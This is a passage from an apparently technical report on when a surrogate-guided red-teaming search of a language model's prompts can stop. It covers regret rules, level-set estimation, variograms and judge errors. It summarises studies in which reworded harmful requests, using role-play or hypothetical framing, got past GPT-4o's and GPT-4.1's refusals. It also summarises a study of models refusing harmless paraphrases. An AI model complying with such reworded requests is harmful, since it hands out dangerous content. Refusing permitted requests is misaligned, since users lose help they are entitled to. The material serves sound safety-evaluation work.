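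Regret-based rules can stop this search if the untested prompts are similar enough to each other, but that similarity isn't enough to show that no failures remain. Even if all 9,500 were near-copies of each other, there would be a 9.1 percent chance that nearly all of them were failures, and the team allows only 5 percent. The (ε, δ) rule would stop the search with up to six independent groups of prompts, but with six, the chance that at least one group consisted of failures would be 44 percent.

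Wilson notes that his simulation method works for other stopping conditions that can be simulated. A team could therefore count the simulated pools in which no untested prompt scores above 0.5. If the prompts were near-copies, 91 percent of the pools would meet this condition, short of the 97.5 percent his rule requires, while practically none would if the prompts were independent.

### Capping the credit for known failures

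Bayesian red teaming partly corrects for this by treating every known failure as if it had only just reached the threshold. Leaving out the penalty for shared wording, the expected improvement becomes

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − min(f⁺, λ), 0)].

Once the search has found one failure, the comparison score stays at λ, however severe later failures are. In the example, the comparison score drops from 0.60 to 0.50, which raises the expected improvement of each untested prompt from 0.0013 to 0.0064. The expected improvement would still be 0.0064 if the record score were 1.00.

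That is still below the stopping threshold of 0.01, so the search would stop with the same 867 failures expected. The sum of the values over the whole pool, however, is about 60, which is 867 failures multiplied by the 0.07 by which they exceed the failure threshold on average.

The single value and the sum both depend on how far the surrogate predicts a score will exceed the failure threshold, so neither measures the number of failures. If the surrogate predicts a mean of 0.505 for a prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the prompt has an 84 percent chance of being a failure. But its capped expected improvement is only 0.0054, less than that of a prompt with a 9.1 percent chance. Lowering the stopping threshold cannot fully solve this, because a prompt can be almost certain to fail by an arbitrarily small margin.

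Lee and colleagues use the cap only to choose tests. Even without the problem of small margins, it would be an awkward stopping rule. The weight on shared wording changes during the campaign, so the same expected improvement could mean different things in different rounds.

### Classifying every prompt

Level-set estimation classifies every input as above or below a threshold, instead of searching for the maximum. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) introduced a widely used version. One application used chlorophyll measurements taken by a boat to map the areas of a lake with too much algae. The highest reading alone would not have shown where those areas were.

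Their algorithm gives each input the same kind of range as the gap rule, and keeps only the part that is consistent with the ranges from earlier rounds. Applied to a prompt pool with no tolerance for error, it works as follows:

- If the whole range is above the failure threshold, the prompt goes on the list of failures.
- If the whole range is at or below the threshold, the algorithm clears the prompt.
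- If the range crosses the threshold, the prompt stays undecided.

The next test goes to the most ambiguous undecided prompt. Using only the current range, the ambiguity is

√βₜ σₜ(x) − |μₜ(x) − λ|,

which is large when the surrogate is uncertain or the predicted score is close to the threshold. The search stops when no prompt is undecided.

Maximisation can use the same ranges. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) presents one algorithm for both maximisation and level-set estimation. In maximisation, the algorithm discards an input once its upper limit falls below the highest lower limit in the pool, whereas in level-set estimation the upper limit has to fall below the threshold. In the example, ranges of two standard deviations put the upper limit of each of the 9,500 untested prompts at 0.60. A known failure with a score of 1 would therefore rule them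 all out as the maximum, but none could be cleared as harmless.

To clear them with these ranges, the team would need σ to fall below 0.1, assuming the predicted means stayed at 0.30. That is a weak standard, because a prompt with σ = 0.1 still has a 2.3 percent chance of being a failure. Wider ranges are safer but require more testing:

| Width of the range, in standard deviations | σ needed to clear a prompt | Distance within which one noise-free test is enough | Failures expected if σ only just meets this for all 9,500 |
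|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.77 ℓ | 216 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.47 ℓ | 13 |
| 4.4 | 0.045 | 0.31 ℓ | 0.05 |
| 7.1 | 0.028 | 0.19 ℓ | Practically none |

The distances assume the squared exponential kernel. The last row uses the width for which Gotovos and colleagues prove their guarantee, at test 500 with δ = 0.05. Their proof uses the same βₜ as Srinivas and colleagues, but their experiments use a width of 3 because they considered the theoretical value fairly conservative. The required σ of 0.028 is half the 0.056 that the gap rule needed to rule out scores above 0.70, because the failure threshold is half as far above the predicted mean as 0.70 is.

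Their guarantee also includes a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the search ends after a finite number of tests, and any input placed on the wrong side of the threshold scores within ε of it. With ε = 0.1 and ranges of two standard deviations, the algorithm would clear all 9,500 prompts in the example immediately, because their upper limit of 0.60 exceeds the threshold by no more than 0.1. Clearing a prompt would then mean only that it probably scores no higher than 0.60. A red team that wants cleared prompts to score at most 0.50 would need to run the algorithm with a threshold of 0.40.

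The proof assumes a known Gaussian process. If the length scale is set too long, the algorithm can rule out prompts as failures when the search has barely examined them. The original algorithm never reconsiders a classification, so it can't correct these mistakes. Bogunovic and colleagues allowed discarded points to return in a tuning experiment where they kept re-estimating the kernel. A red team should likewise let the search return to prompts it has ruled out as the kernel estimate changes.

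### Borderline prompts

A search with no tolerance may never end, because some prompts score almost exactly at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, a prompt averages 0.49 over repeated runs, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The team would need about 100 runs to place the prompt below the threshold, using ranges of two standard deviations and only that prompt's own scores. If the prompt averaged 0.499, the team would need about 10,000 runs.

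Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*. They ran searches on three standard functions, using grids of 400 points, and on measurements from silicon ingots, using grids of 19,481 points. When the rule was to stop once every point was classified, the search often ran out of budget first, and on the ingots it always did.

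Their alternative adds a third list, for inputs whose scores lie within ε/2 of the threshold. For each input, they calculate

r(x) = min{P(above λ), P(at or below λ), P(outside the margin)},

and stop when the sum of r(x) over the pool is at most the allowed error probability. They prove that all three lists are then correct with at least the required confidence, if the surrogate is right. A borderline prompt no longer delays the search, because P(outside the margin) shrinks as repeated tests confirm that its score is close to the threshold.

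Assuming a margin of 0.45 to 0.55, the smallest of the three probabilities for each untested prompt in the example is its 9.1 percent chance of being a failure. The sum is therefore the expected number of untested failures, 867, and it has to fall to 0.05 before the search stops. If σ dropped to 0.1 everywhere, the sum would still be about 216. The rule ignores correlations when it adds the probabilities, so it can continue the search longer than necessary, and Ishibashi and colleagues found that it tended to be conservative. In their experiments, it stopped the search once accuracy had levelled off, but they tested only two-dimensional problems and left high-dimensional ones to future work.

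They compared it with an earlier rule that stops when the estimated F-score is high enough. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flagged inputs that are above the threshold, and the share of inputs above the threshold that the search has flagged. It can be high even when the search has missed many failures. A search that raised no false alarms but missed 83 of 867 failures would still have an F-score of 0.95.

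*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) tackles problems with up to 1,000 dimensions. It explains that successful high-dimensional optimisers do not transfer directly to level set estimation because they concentrate on small promising regions and neglect the rest of the space. That is acceptable when looking for one optimum, but it leaves most inputs poorly classified. The paper's method concentrates on regions around the threshold and uses a second, global surrogate to classify everything else. It still runs until a fixed budget is spent.

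When a model's responses to the same prompt vary randomly, an average score can hide rare failures. A prompt that scores 0.1 in 95 percent of runs and 1.0 in the other 5 percent has an average of 0.145, so a level set based on average scores would leave it out. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) instead classifies inputs by the probability that their output falls in a forbidden region. A team could use this approach to list every prompt with, for example, more than a 1 percent chance of a severe response.

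### Collecting failures on a budget

A third goal of many campaigns is to find as many failures as possible before the budget runs out. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) calls this active search, and distinguishes it from active surveying, which estimates what share of a collection belongs to a given class. A level-set search often has to test a prompt just to confirm that it is harmless, but an active search has no reason to do so unless the result would help to find failures elsewhere.

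The number of failures found this way is a poor guide to the number that exist. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves that no method with a practical running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of what the best possible strategy would find on average. This is a worst-case result, and the paper's own method usually did much better than earlier ones. Still, a low count could mean either that the model is safe or that its failures are hard to find in the pool.

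A team can also use one search to locate failures and a separate sample to measure how common they are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for control systems. It uses a Gaussian process to map where failures are likely. It then samples more heavily from that region and corrects for the extra draws when estimating the failure probability.

### When the worst failure is the right target

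The maximum is the right target when a single result would settle the decision. Suppose a developer will not release a model if any prompt in the pool scores above 0.90. The team can stop as soon as it finds one such prompt, because classifying the 867 milder failures would not change the decision.

If the search finds no prompt scoring above 0.90, the release decision depends on whether the pool contains one. With a record of 0.60, the team can now accept a regret of up to 0.30 instead of 0.10. Each untested prompt has a 0.003 percent chance of scoring above 0.90, so the expected number of such prompts is 0.3. The (ε, δ) rule could stop the search if the prompts formed at most about 800 independent groups, compared with six when the limit was 0.70. A regret-based rule is therefore much more practical when the bar for severity is high.

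It also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the surrogate, because 0.90 is four standard deviations above the predicted mean. If the correct standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.15, the expected number of prompts above 0.90 would be 13. The expected number of ordinary failures would rise by a much smaller proportion, from 867 to about 1,500.

Gotovos and colleagues offer a compromise between the two targets by setting the threshold at a fixed share of the unknown maximum. A team could use it to find every failure at least 80 percent as severe as the worst one. This takes more tests, because the search has to estimate the maximum as well as classify the inputs. In their lake experiment, a simple version got the maximum wrong and never corrected the error. A relative threshold also has a drawback in safety testing, because a higher worst score raises the threshold for every other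 failure. If the worst score is 1, the threshold becomes 0.80, and failures scoring 0.55 or 0.75 no longer count.

Developers who want to fix a model's failures need to find more than the worst one. If they train the model to refuse only the prompt that scored 1, the next-worst failure becomes the worst, and they can't tell from a search that stopped at 1 what that failure is or how many others need fixing.

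## Whether failure scores are smooth enough to predict

Failure scores are smooth enough to help choose the next test in a search, but probably not smooth enough to justify stopping the search. Every surrogate-based stopping rule depends on smoothness, meaning that prompts close together in the embedding have similar failure scores. A team can check its own data for smoothness, and several recent experiments give an idea of how much to expect.

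### Measuring smoothness with a variogram

A variogram plots how much two scores typically differ against the distance between their prompts. To make one, a team takes every pair of tests, sorts the pairs into bins by distance, and calculates for each bin

γ(d) = ½ × the average of (yᵢ − yⱼ)², over all pairs about d apart.

With the factor of ½, the strict name is semivariogram, and its values are on the same scale as a variance. If the scores follow a Gaussian process with a constant mean, then

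γ(d) = τ² + v − k(d),

where τ² is the noise variance, v is the prior variance and k(d) is the covariance of two scores at distance d. The variogram therefore estimates the kernel directly from the data.

For smooth scores, the curve starts low, because neighbouring prompts score alike, and rises until prompts are too far apart for their scores to be related. The range describes this distance, much like the length scale. The nugget is the curve's height for prompts almost no distance apart.

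The nugget combines judge noise with real differences in score between prompts that the embedding places very close together. A team can separate the two by running the same prompts twice, which measures the noise alone. The table below shows two versions of the pool in the running example. In both, the standard deviation is 0.15 for the scores and 0.05 for the judge's noise. In the second, 44 percent of the variance in the true scores is specific to individual prompts and not shared with their neighbours.

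| Pair of tests | γ, smooth pool | γ, pool with a large nugget |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run twice | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Two prompts almost no distance apart | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 ℓ apart | 0.0051 | 0.0140 |
| 1 ℓ apart | 0.0114 | 0.0174 |
| 2 ℓ apart | 0.0220 | 0.0233 |
| 3 ℓ apart | 0.0248 | 0.0249 |

In the second pool, testing a prompt's neighbours can never reduce its standard deviation below 0.10. To rule out scores above 0.70, the gap rule needed a standard deviation of 0.056, or about 0.09 if the team checked only once. With predicted means still at 0.30, the rule could not stop the search until the team had tested the whole pool. A surrogate that treats the entire nugget as judge noise will leave out this minimum, so its standard deviations will be too small.

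Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, fitted variograms to prompts, although they measured accuracy and not safety. Their prompts were system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and each prompt's score was the model's accuracy on a set of tasks. They fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a)),

where c₀ is the nugget and a is the range. Distances are cosine distances, which are 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

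| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating apps as an agent | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated. But under their formula, the correlation at that distance is still 0.37, and it falls to 0.05 only at three times that distance. All three tasks used the same embedding and target model, yet one range was almost four times the others. A team can't assume that a range measured on one kind of failure applies to another.

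Failure scores are probably rougher than these accuracies. Each accuracy is an average over 90 to 1,000 tasks, so the model's behaviour on any one task has little effect, whereas a failure score comes from a single prompt. The system prompts were also successive revisions by the same optimisation software, so close neighbours often shared most of their text.

A variogram can also look reassuring when a pool contains isolated failures. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 prompts score 0.95 while the prompts around them score about 0.30. These 10 would raise the curve by only about 0.0004, compared with a total height of 0.025. A random sample of 500 would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, and then they would not affect the curve at all.

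### Checking the surrogate on held-out prompts

A team can also check whether the surrogate is calibrated, meaning that its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. The team sets aside, say, 200 random prompts and records the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation for each before testing them. Allowing for judge noise, about 190 of the 200 scores should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction. If only 170 do, the surrogate is overconfident, and any stopping rule that uses it will tend to stop the search too early.

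Checking the surrogate's predictions separately for prompts near earlier tests and prompts far from them helps, because good predictions in one group can hide bad ones in the other. If a pool contains many near-copies, most randomly held-out prompts will have a near-copy among the tested ones. Random holdout is still a fair check of how well the surrogate predicts the average prompt in the pool, but a team has to hold out whole topics to test it on unfamiliar ones.

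Calibration can show that a surrogate is wrong, but it can't confirm the very small probabilities that stopping rules use. If all 200 held-out scores fall inside their ranges, the true share outside could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or about 140 of the remaining 9,300 prompts. The union bound in the running example needs each prompt to have at most about a 1 in 190,000 chance of falling outside. Confirming that would take about 570,000 tests, 57 times the size of the pool. The team has to assume that the normal distribution is accurate for probabilities too small to test.

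### Evidence that failures cluster

The most direct evidence for smoothness comes from Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five responses to each prompt. They then generated another 150 responses per prompt to find hidden failures, which are prompts with no failure in the first five responses but at least one in the 150.

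Five responses per prompt gave nearly the same overall failure rate as the longer run (7.50 against 7.54 percent for Qwen, and 0.63 percent both times for Gemma), but missed many of the prompts responsible. Of the 4,923 prompts with no early failure on Qwen, 790 turned out to be hidden failures, as did 214 of 5,610 on Gemma. A prompt that fails in 2 percent of responses has a 90 percent chance of passing five tests and a 5 percent chance of passing 150.

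Broadwater and Broadwater then asked whether the first five responses could predict which prompts had hidden failures. They trained a model made of decision trees on each prompt's embedding and simple text features, and had it rank the prompts with no early failure. To keep near-copies from making the task easy, they always trained it on prompts with different intents from those it ranked. The table shows the share of all hidden failures in the top 10 percent of each ranking.

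| How the top 10 percent was chosen | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 10% | 10% |
| Longest prompts | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Most early failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Trained model | 25.4% | 18.7% |

The method in the third row uses only the results of nearby prompts, so it tests smoothness almost directly. It did almost as well as the trained model. For Gemma, however, picking the longest prompts also did nearly as well, so some of Gemma's predictability may have little to do with meaning. The trained model's 95 percent interval for Gemma runs from 13.4 to 23.6 percent.

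Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Manifold of Failure* that failures form large connected regions. They placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirect the request was and how much authority the prompt's writer claimed, and used 15,000 tests to look for the worst failure in each cell. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells they filled contained a score above 0.5, so nearly all of the filled area was one region of failure.

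The grid is weaker evidence of smoothness than it looks because it keeps only the highest score in each cell. Llama's 394 cells received an average of 38 tests each. If every test had a 7 percent chance of failing, regardless of where it fell on the grid, about 94 percent of the cells would still contain at least one failure. The map shows that failures are possible almost everywhere, but it doesn't show whether one prompt's score predicts its neighbour's, which a surrogate relies on.

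### Evidence that similar prompts behave differently

The same method gave a much rougher map for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Of its 227 filled cells, 146 contained a failure, and safe cells were scattered among them. Munshi and colleagues conclude that small changes to a prompt can flip this model between safe and unsafe responses. Uneven testing could explain part of this pattern, since a cell with only a few tests is more likely to look safe. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, and its map was almost flat. Early scores that uniform can also lead a surrogate to learn too long a length scale.

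In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested the effect of small changes in wording. Heverin took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused, and reworded every request 25 times, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin then classified the responses by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent, but 27.7 percent of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8 percent of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one variant that got some or all of the harmful content.

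These figures support both sides. A surrogate could learn which requests are vulnerable, because the failures clustered by request. All 71 of GPT-4o's failures came from 18 requests. If they had fallen at random among the variants, about 67 percent of the requests would have had at least one, more than twice the actual share. What a request asked for also mattered more than its wording. Variants asking for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, succeeded 16 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 24 percent on GPT-4.1, while those asking for malware code never did.

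A surrogate would have much more trouble learning which wordings cause failures. The 18 vulnerable requests averaged about four failures in 25 variants. A team that tested three random variants of such a request would see only refusals 58 percent of the time. A surrogate that treated the variants as near-copies would then predict, with great confidence, that the other 22 would also be refused.

Heverin's design may overstate the roughness, because each variant ran only once and a second run of the same wording might also have given a different result. Some of the rewordings also asked for less detail or a more abstract answer, so they changed the request as well as its wording.

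Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) turned off random sampling in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, so randomness is a smaller concern there. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts with several paraphrases of each harmless request, to find cases where a model refuses one wording but accepts others. For every refused prompt, their software finds the five most similar accepted prompts and calculates a confusion score. The score rises with differences in the embeddings of individual words, in the probabilities the model assigns to those words, and in how predictable each text is to the model overall. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

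Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7 percent of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was 40.9 percent and Qwen's was 0.4 percent. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how they treat similar prompts, so a team can't reuse one model's kernel for the other just because their failure rates are similar.

ParaGuard is weaker evidence of how often a harmful prompt's score would flip. The confusion rate is not the share of paraphrases that get a different decision, and a high confusion score could partly mean that the two prompts are less alike than they seem. The prompts are also harmless, so a refusal in this experiment is overcautious. On Mistral 7B, confusion was less common among refusals of risky-looking paraphrases (about 28 percent) than among refusals of close, low-risk ones (59 percent), so refusals may be more consistent where the danger is more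 obvious.

### What a useful ranking leaves behind

Both sets of findings can be true because failures cluster by topic and type of request, while the outcome for any one prompt within a cluster remains hard to predict. Testing more prompts of the kinds that have already produced failures will therefore find more of them. A wrong prediction wastes only one test if the search continues, but if it leads the team to stop, the failure stays in the model.

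The hidden-failure experiment shows that a ranking can help find failures without establishing that it is safe to stop. Suppose a team tests the top 10 percent of the Qwen ranking in depth and then stops. It finds 201 hidden failures, compared with about 79 if it had chosen the same number of prompts at random, but 589 remain among the other 4,430 prompts. The failure rate among those untested prompts is 13.3 percent, only slightly below the original 16.0 percent. On Gemma, the rate falls from 3.8 to 3.4 percent. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish safety, and they do not treat the scores as calibrated probabilities.

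Knowing whether a Qwen prompt ranks in the top 10 percent explains about 5 percent of the variance in whether it is a hidden failure. The exact scores would explain somewhat more, and chance variation in the 150 responses accounts for some of the remaining variance. In the running example, the gap rule required testing to remove 86 percent of the variance for every untested prompt. The two percentages measure different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

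More tests and better embeddings would narrow the gap. A surrogate that learns from other models' failures, as ProEval's does, might also pick up similarities that text embeddings miss. But none of these experiments shows that a surrogate can rule out an isolated failure within a region of refusals, as a claim of exhaustion requires. Until a team has measured a small nugget and good calibration on its own pool, it should use the surrogate only to decide what to test and base any claim about remaining failures on other evidence.

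### Random responses

The proofs behind the stopping rules mostly assume that noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance for every prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how stable refusals are by running 876 harmful requests on four open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random responses are). Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

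The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Across five runs at the highest temperature alone, it changed for 13 to 24 percent. Even at temperature 0, where responses should be identical, it changed for 5 to 12 percent. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and labels may change less often for larger ones.

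The amount of noise also varied widely between prompts. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. By that standard, 89 percent of copyright requests were unstable but none of the self-harm requests were. If a surrogate uses a single noise level, estimated mostly from requests that the model always refuses, then after one chance refusal of a borderline request it will predict with too much confidence that the request is safe.

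Yes-or-no scoring makes this worse. If a prompt fails with probability p, a single result has variance p(1 − p). For a prompt that fails half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, ten times the judge noise assumed in the running example. The team would need to average 100 runs of that prompt to match the precision the example assumes for one run. For a prompt that fails 10 percent of the time, it would need 36 runs.

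A judge that gives graded scores may not help. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of a judge using a 0-to-10 scale clustered at the two ends. The scores were close to yes-or-no verdicts, but a surrogate would treat every step on the scale as meaningful.

An average can also stay the same while the number of risky prompts changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models at many settings, with 49 responses to each request. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, so the share with at least one success in 49 responses grew. If the failure score is an average over responses,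 a surrogate would show almost no change in the typical prompt. A team that cares about rare failures should model the probability of a failure and state how many responses per prompt its claim covers.

### Judge errors that a search can learn

Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and collected 100 responses to each. They counted a request as successful if any response passed the judge. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 percent. A stricter judge, a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each response was, gave 50 percent. An informal manual review gave about 42 percent.

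With one response per request, both checks had given 0 percent. Repeated sampling therefore uncovered real failures, but the weaker check doubled their apparent number, partly because it accepted incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses would flag about 40 percent of harmless requests after 50 tries each, if its errors are independent.

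The same problem affects the hidden-failure results, because one false flag in 150 responses is enough to create a hidden failure. In a sample that Broadwater and Broadwater checked by hand, the judge and the human agreed on 80 percent of responses, and about a fifth of the responses that the judge flagged were not failures. A false-flag rate of 0.1 percent would turn 14 percent of perfectly safe prompts into apparent hidden failures. The rate can't have been that high on Gemma's responses, because only 3.8 percent of prompts became hidden failures there, but it may have been higher on Qwen's.

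Judges do make different errors on different models. If α is the true share of failures, the share that a judge reports is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true failures it catches and FPR is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both truly fail half the time. A judge that is right on 80 percent of each model's responses could still report failure rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it errs in different directions.

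Many judge errors are systematic, so they don't average out over many tests as random errors would. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same responses from two Llama models. On the 520 responses from Llama-3, the judges' reported success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, while a human reviewer's was 5.0 percent. The highest rate came from a moderation tool that flagged 34 responses the human did not count as successes. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons, which the tool probably flagged because they mentioned the weapon. The lowest rate came from a classifier that missed 16 of the 26 successes the human counted, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation.

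Errors like these depend on the prompt's topic, so a surrogate can learn them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of the responses in a pool, all of them refusals of weapons requests. If weapons requests make up 5 percent of the pool, the judge wrongly flags 40 percent of the responses to them. If real failures occur at a steady 1 percent everywhere, the model will appear to fail far more often on weapons requests than on any other topic, and the search will run most of its tests there. Only about 1 in 41 of the failures it reports from that topic would be real.

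The variogram and the calibration check would not reveal a consistent mistake by the judge, because both compare the surrogate with the judge's scores, and such a mistake makes those scores smoother and easier to predict. The hidden-failure study used the same judge for training and confirmation, so some of the predictability it found could come from the judge's scoring rather than the model's failures.

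A judge's misses are more dangerous than its false alarms when a team is deciding whether to stop. False alarms waste tests, but a person who reads the reported failures will notice them. Misses go unnoticed because nobody reads the responses the judge has marked as harmless. If the judge consistently misses misinformation, the surrogate gets low scores across a large region, its uncertainty there shrinks, and every regret-based rule comes closer to stopping.

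Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a search may learn to score well without producing anything harmful, and they recommend a separate judge for final evaluation. In their own experiments, two of the eight attack methods used the language model that later served as the strict judge, one to write prompts and the other to guide its search. A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first's, so people should also review some responses, including a random sample of those with low scores.

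Reviewers can start with the responses on which judges disagree. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human reviewer identified. Reading only the split responses would take a small fraction of the work of reading them all, but it would not catch a failure that every judge missed.

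## Whether the space of prompts is bounded in a useful sense

The set of possible prompts is finite because every model limits the length of its input. That does little to help a team decide when to stop, since no campaign could cover more than a tiny fraction of the set. A team gets a useful bound only by narrowing the search, for example to a list of prompts, and any claim that the search was exhaustive then applies only to the narrower set.

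### A finite set that nobody can search

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ would remain.

For a finite set, the β of Srinivas and colleagues depends on the logarithm of the set's size, so going from 10,000 prompts to 10¹⁰⁰ strings raises √β only from 7.1 to about 22. The larger obstacle is making the surrogate certain enough about every string. To rule out scores above 0.70 in the running example, σ would have to fall to 0.018 everywhere. A single noise-free test achieves that only for strings within about 0.12 length scales of the one tested, and the team has only 500 tests.

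Embeddings are bounded too, but most points in an embedding space match no text. The theorem for continuous spaces requires a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the guarantee must also cover points that match no text. If the surrogate's highest upper limit lies at one of these points, the team has no prompt to test there, and the gap between the upper and lower limits may not close.

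### What 768 dimensions do to the guarantee

For a continuous space with d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues use

βₜ = 2 ln(2π²t²/3δ) + 2d ln(t² d b r √(ln(4da/δ))),

where r is the width of the space, and a and b describe how steep the score function is likely to be. The table sets all three constants to 1, as Wang and colleagues do in their worked comparisons, with t = 500 and δ = 0.05. The last column is the largest σ at which the GP-UCB bound certifies a regret of 0.1.

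| Dimensions | √β | Largest σ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.002 |
| 768 | 177 | 0.0003 |

With a judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the team could not reduce σ to 0.0003 even for one prompt. Running all 500 tests on that prompt would leave σ at 0.0022, about eight times too high. Choosing more favourable constants hardly helps, since making b a hundred times smaller lowers √β only from 177 to 155.

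The figure is so high because the proof uses an imaginary grid, which here has about 10⁶⁷⁶² points, far more than the number of 20-token strings. Counting strings instead would give a √β of 177 only for prompts of about 1,350 tokens, so for short prompts the continuous version of the guarantee is much weaker than the finite one.

A covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a space, expresses the same difficulty as a number of tests. In the running example, the gap rule needed a noise-free test within about 0.4 length scales of every prompt. In a cube one length scale wide, a simple grid achieves this with 4 tests in two dimensions, 81 in four and 4,096 in six. Neighbouring tests share information, so somewhat fewer might be enough, but the number still multiplies with each added dimension.

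Information gain measures how much a set of tests reveals about the whole score function. Each test adds

½ ln(1 + σ²/τ²),

where σ is the surrogate's uncertainty about the prompt just before the test and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.05, 500 tests of unrelated prompts have a total gain of 576, while 500 runs of a single prompt have a gain of 4.2. A high total sounds like good news, but it is a bad sign for stopping. It means that the earlier tests did little to predict the later ones, so they probably say little about the untested prompts either.

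Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, showed how quickly the maximum gain grows for Matérn kernels. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

T^(d/(2ν + d)),

where T is the number of tests and ν is the kernel's smoothness setting. With ν = 2.5, doubling the number of tests raises this by 22 percent in two dimensions and by 99 percent in 768. In the larger space, almost every test can be as informative as the first.

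With this growth rate, halving the bound on average regret takes about 7 times as many tests in two dimensions, 21 times as many in six and 10⁹³ times as many in 768. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) proves that any search method needs a number of tests that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) to guarantee a regret of ε, which gives the same multiples. Both results are for the hardest functions that the kernel allows. A real target's scores may be much easier to search, but a team can't base a guarantee on that assumption.

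### Fewer dimensions or a smaller region

A team could compress the embedding to its 10 most important dimensions, which would lower √β from 177 to about 19. But prompts that differ only in the discarded dimensions would share a point, and any difference in their failure scores would become part of the nugget. The guarantee would cover only the average score at each point, so it could miss one harmful prompt among many harmless ones.

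Searching a small region, such as the area around a known failure, also makes the problem easier. Wang and colleagues note that stopping rules based on local convexity, meaning that the function has a single simple peak nearby, either switch to a local search method or certify only local regret. A red team could use such a rule to conclude that it has probably found the worst version of a known failure, but it would learn nothing about failures elsewhere.

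### What each restriction lets a team claim

In practice, teams restrict the search in four main ways:

| Search space | Claim if the search covers it and finds no failures |
|---|---|
| A fixed prompt pool | None of these prompts failed in k runs each |
| An edit neighbourhood | No text within m word replacements of these prompts failed |
| A list of strategies | No listed combination of request and strategy worked |
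| A generator model | This model, with these instructions, rarely writes a prompt that causes a failure |

A small pool needs no stopping rule, because the team can test all of it. At 5 cents per test, the 9,500 untested prompts in the running example would cost $475. The surrogate could still help the team find failures sooner, but once every prompt has been tested, the team's claim about the pool doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy. If each test needs $50 of expert review, testing the remaining prompts would cost $475,000, and a stopping rule becomes worthwhile.

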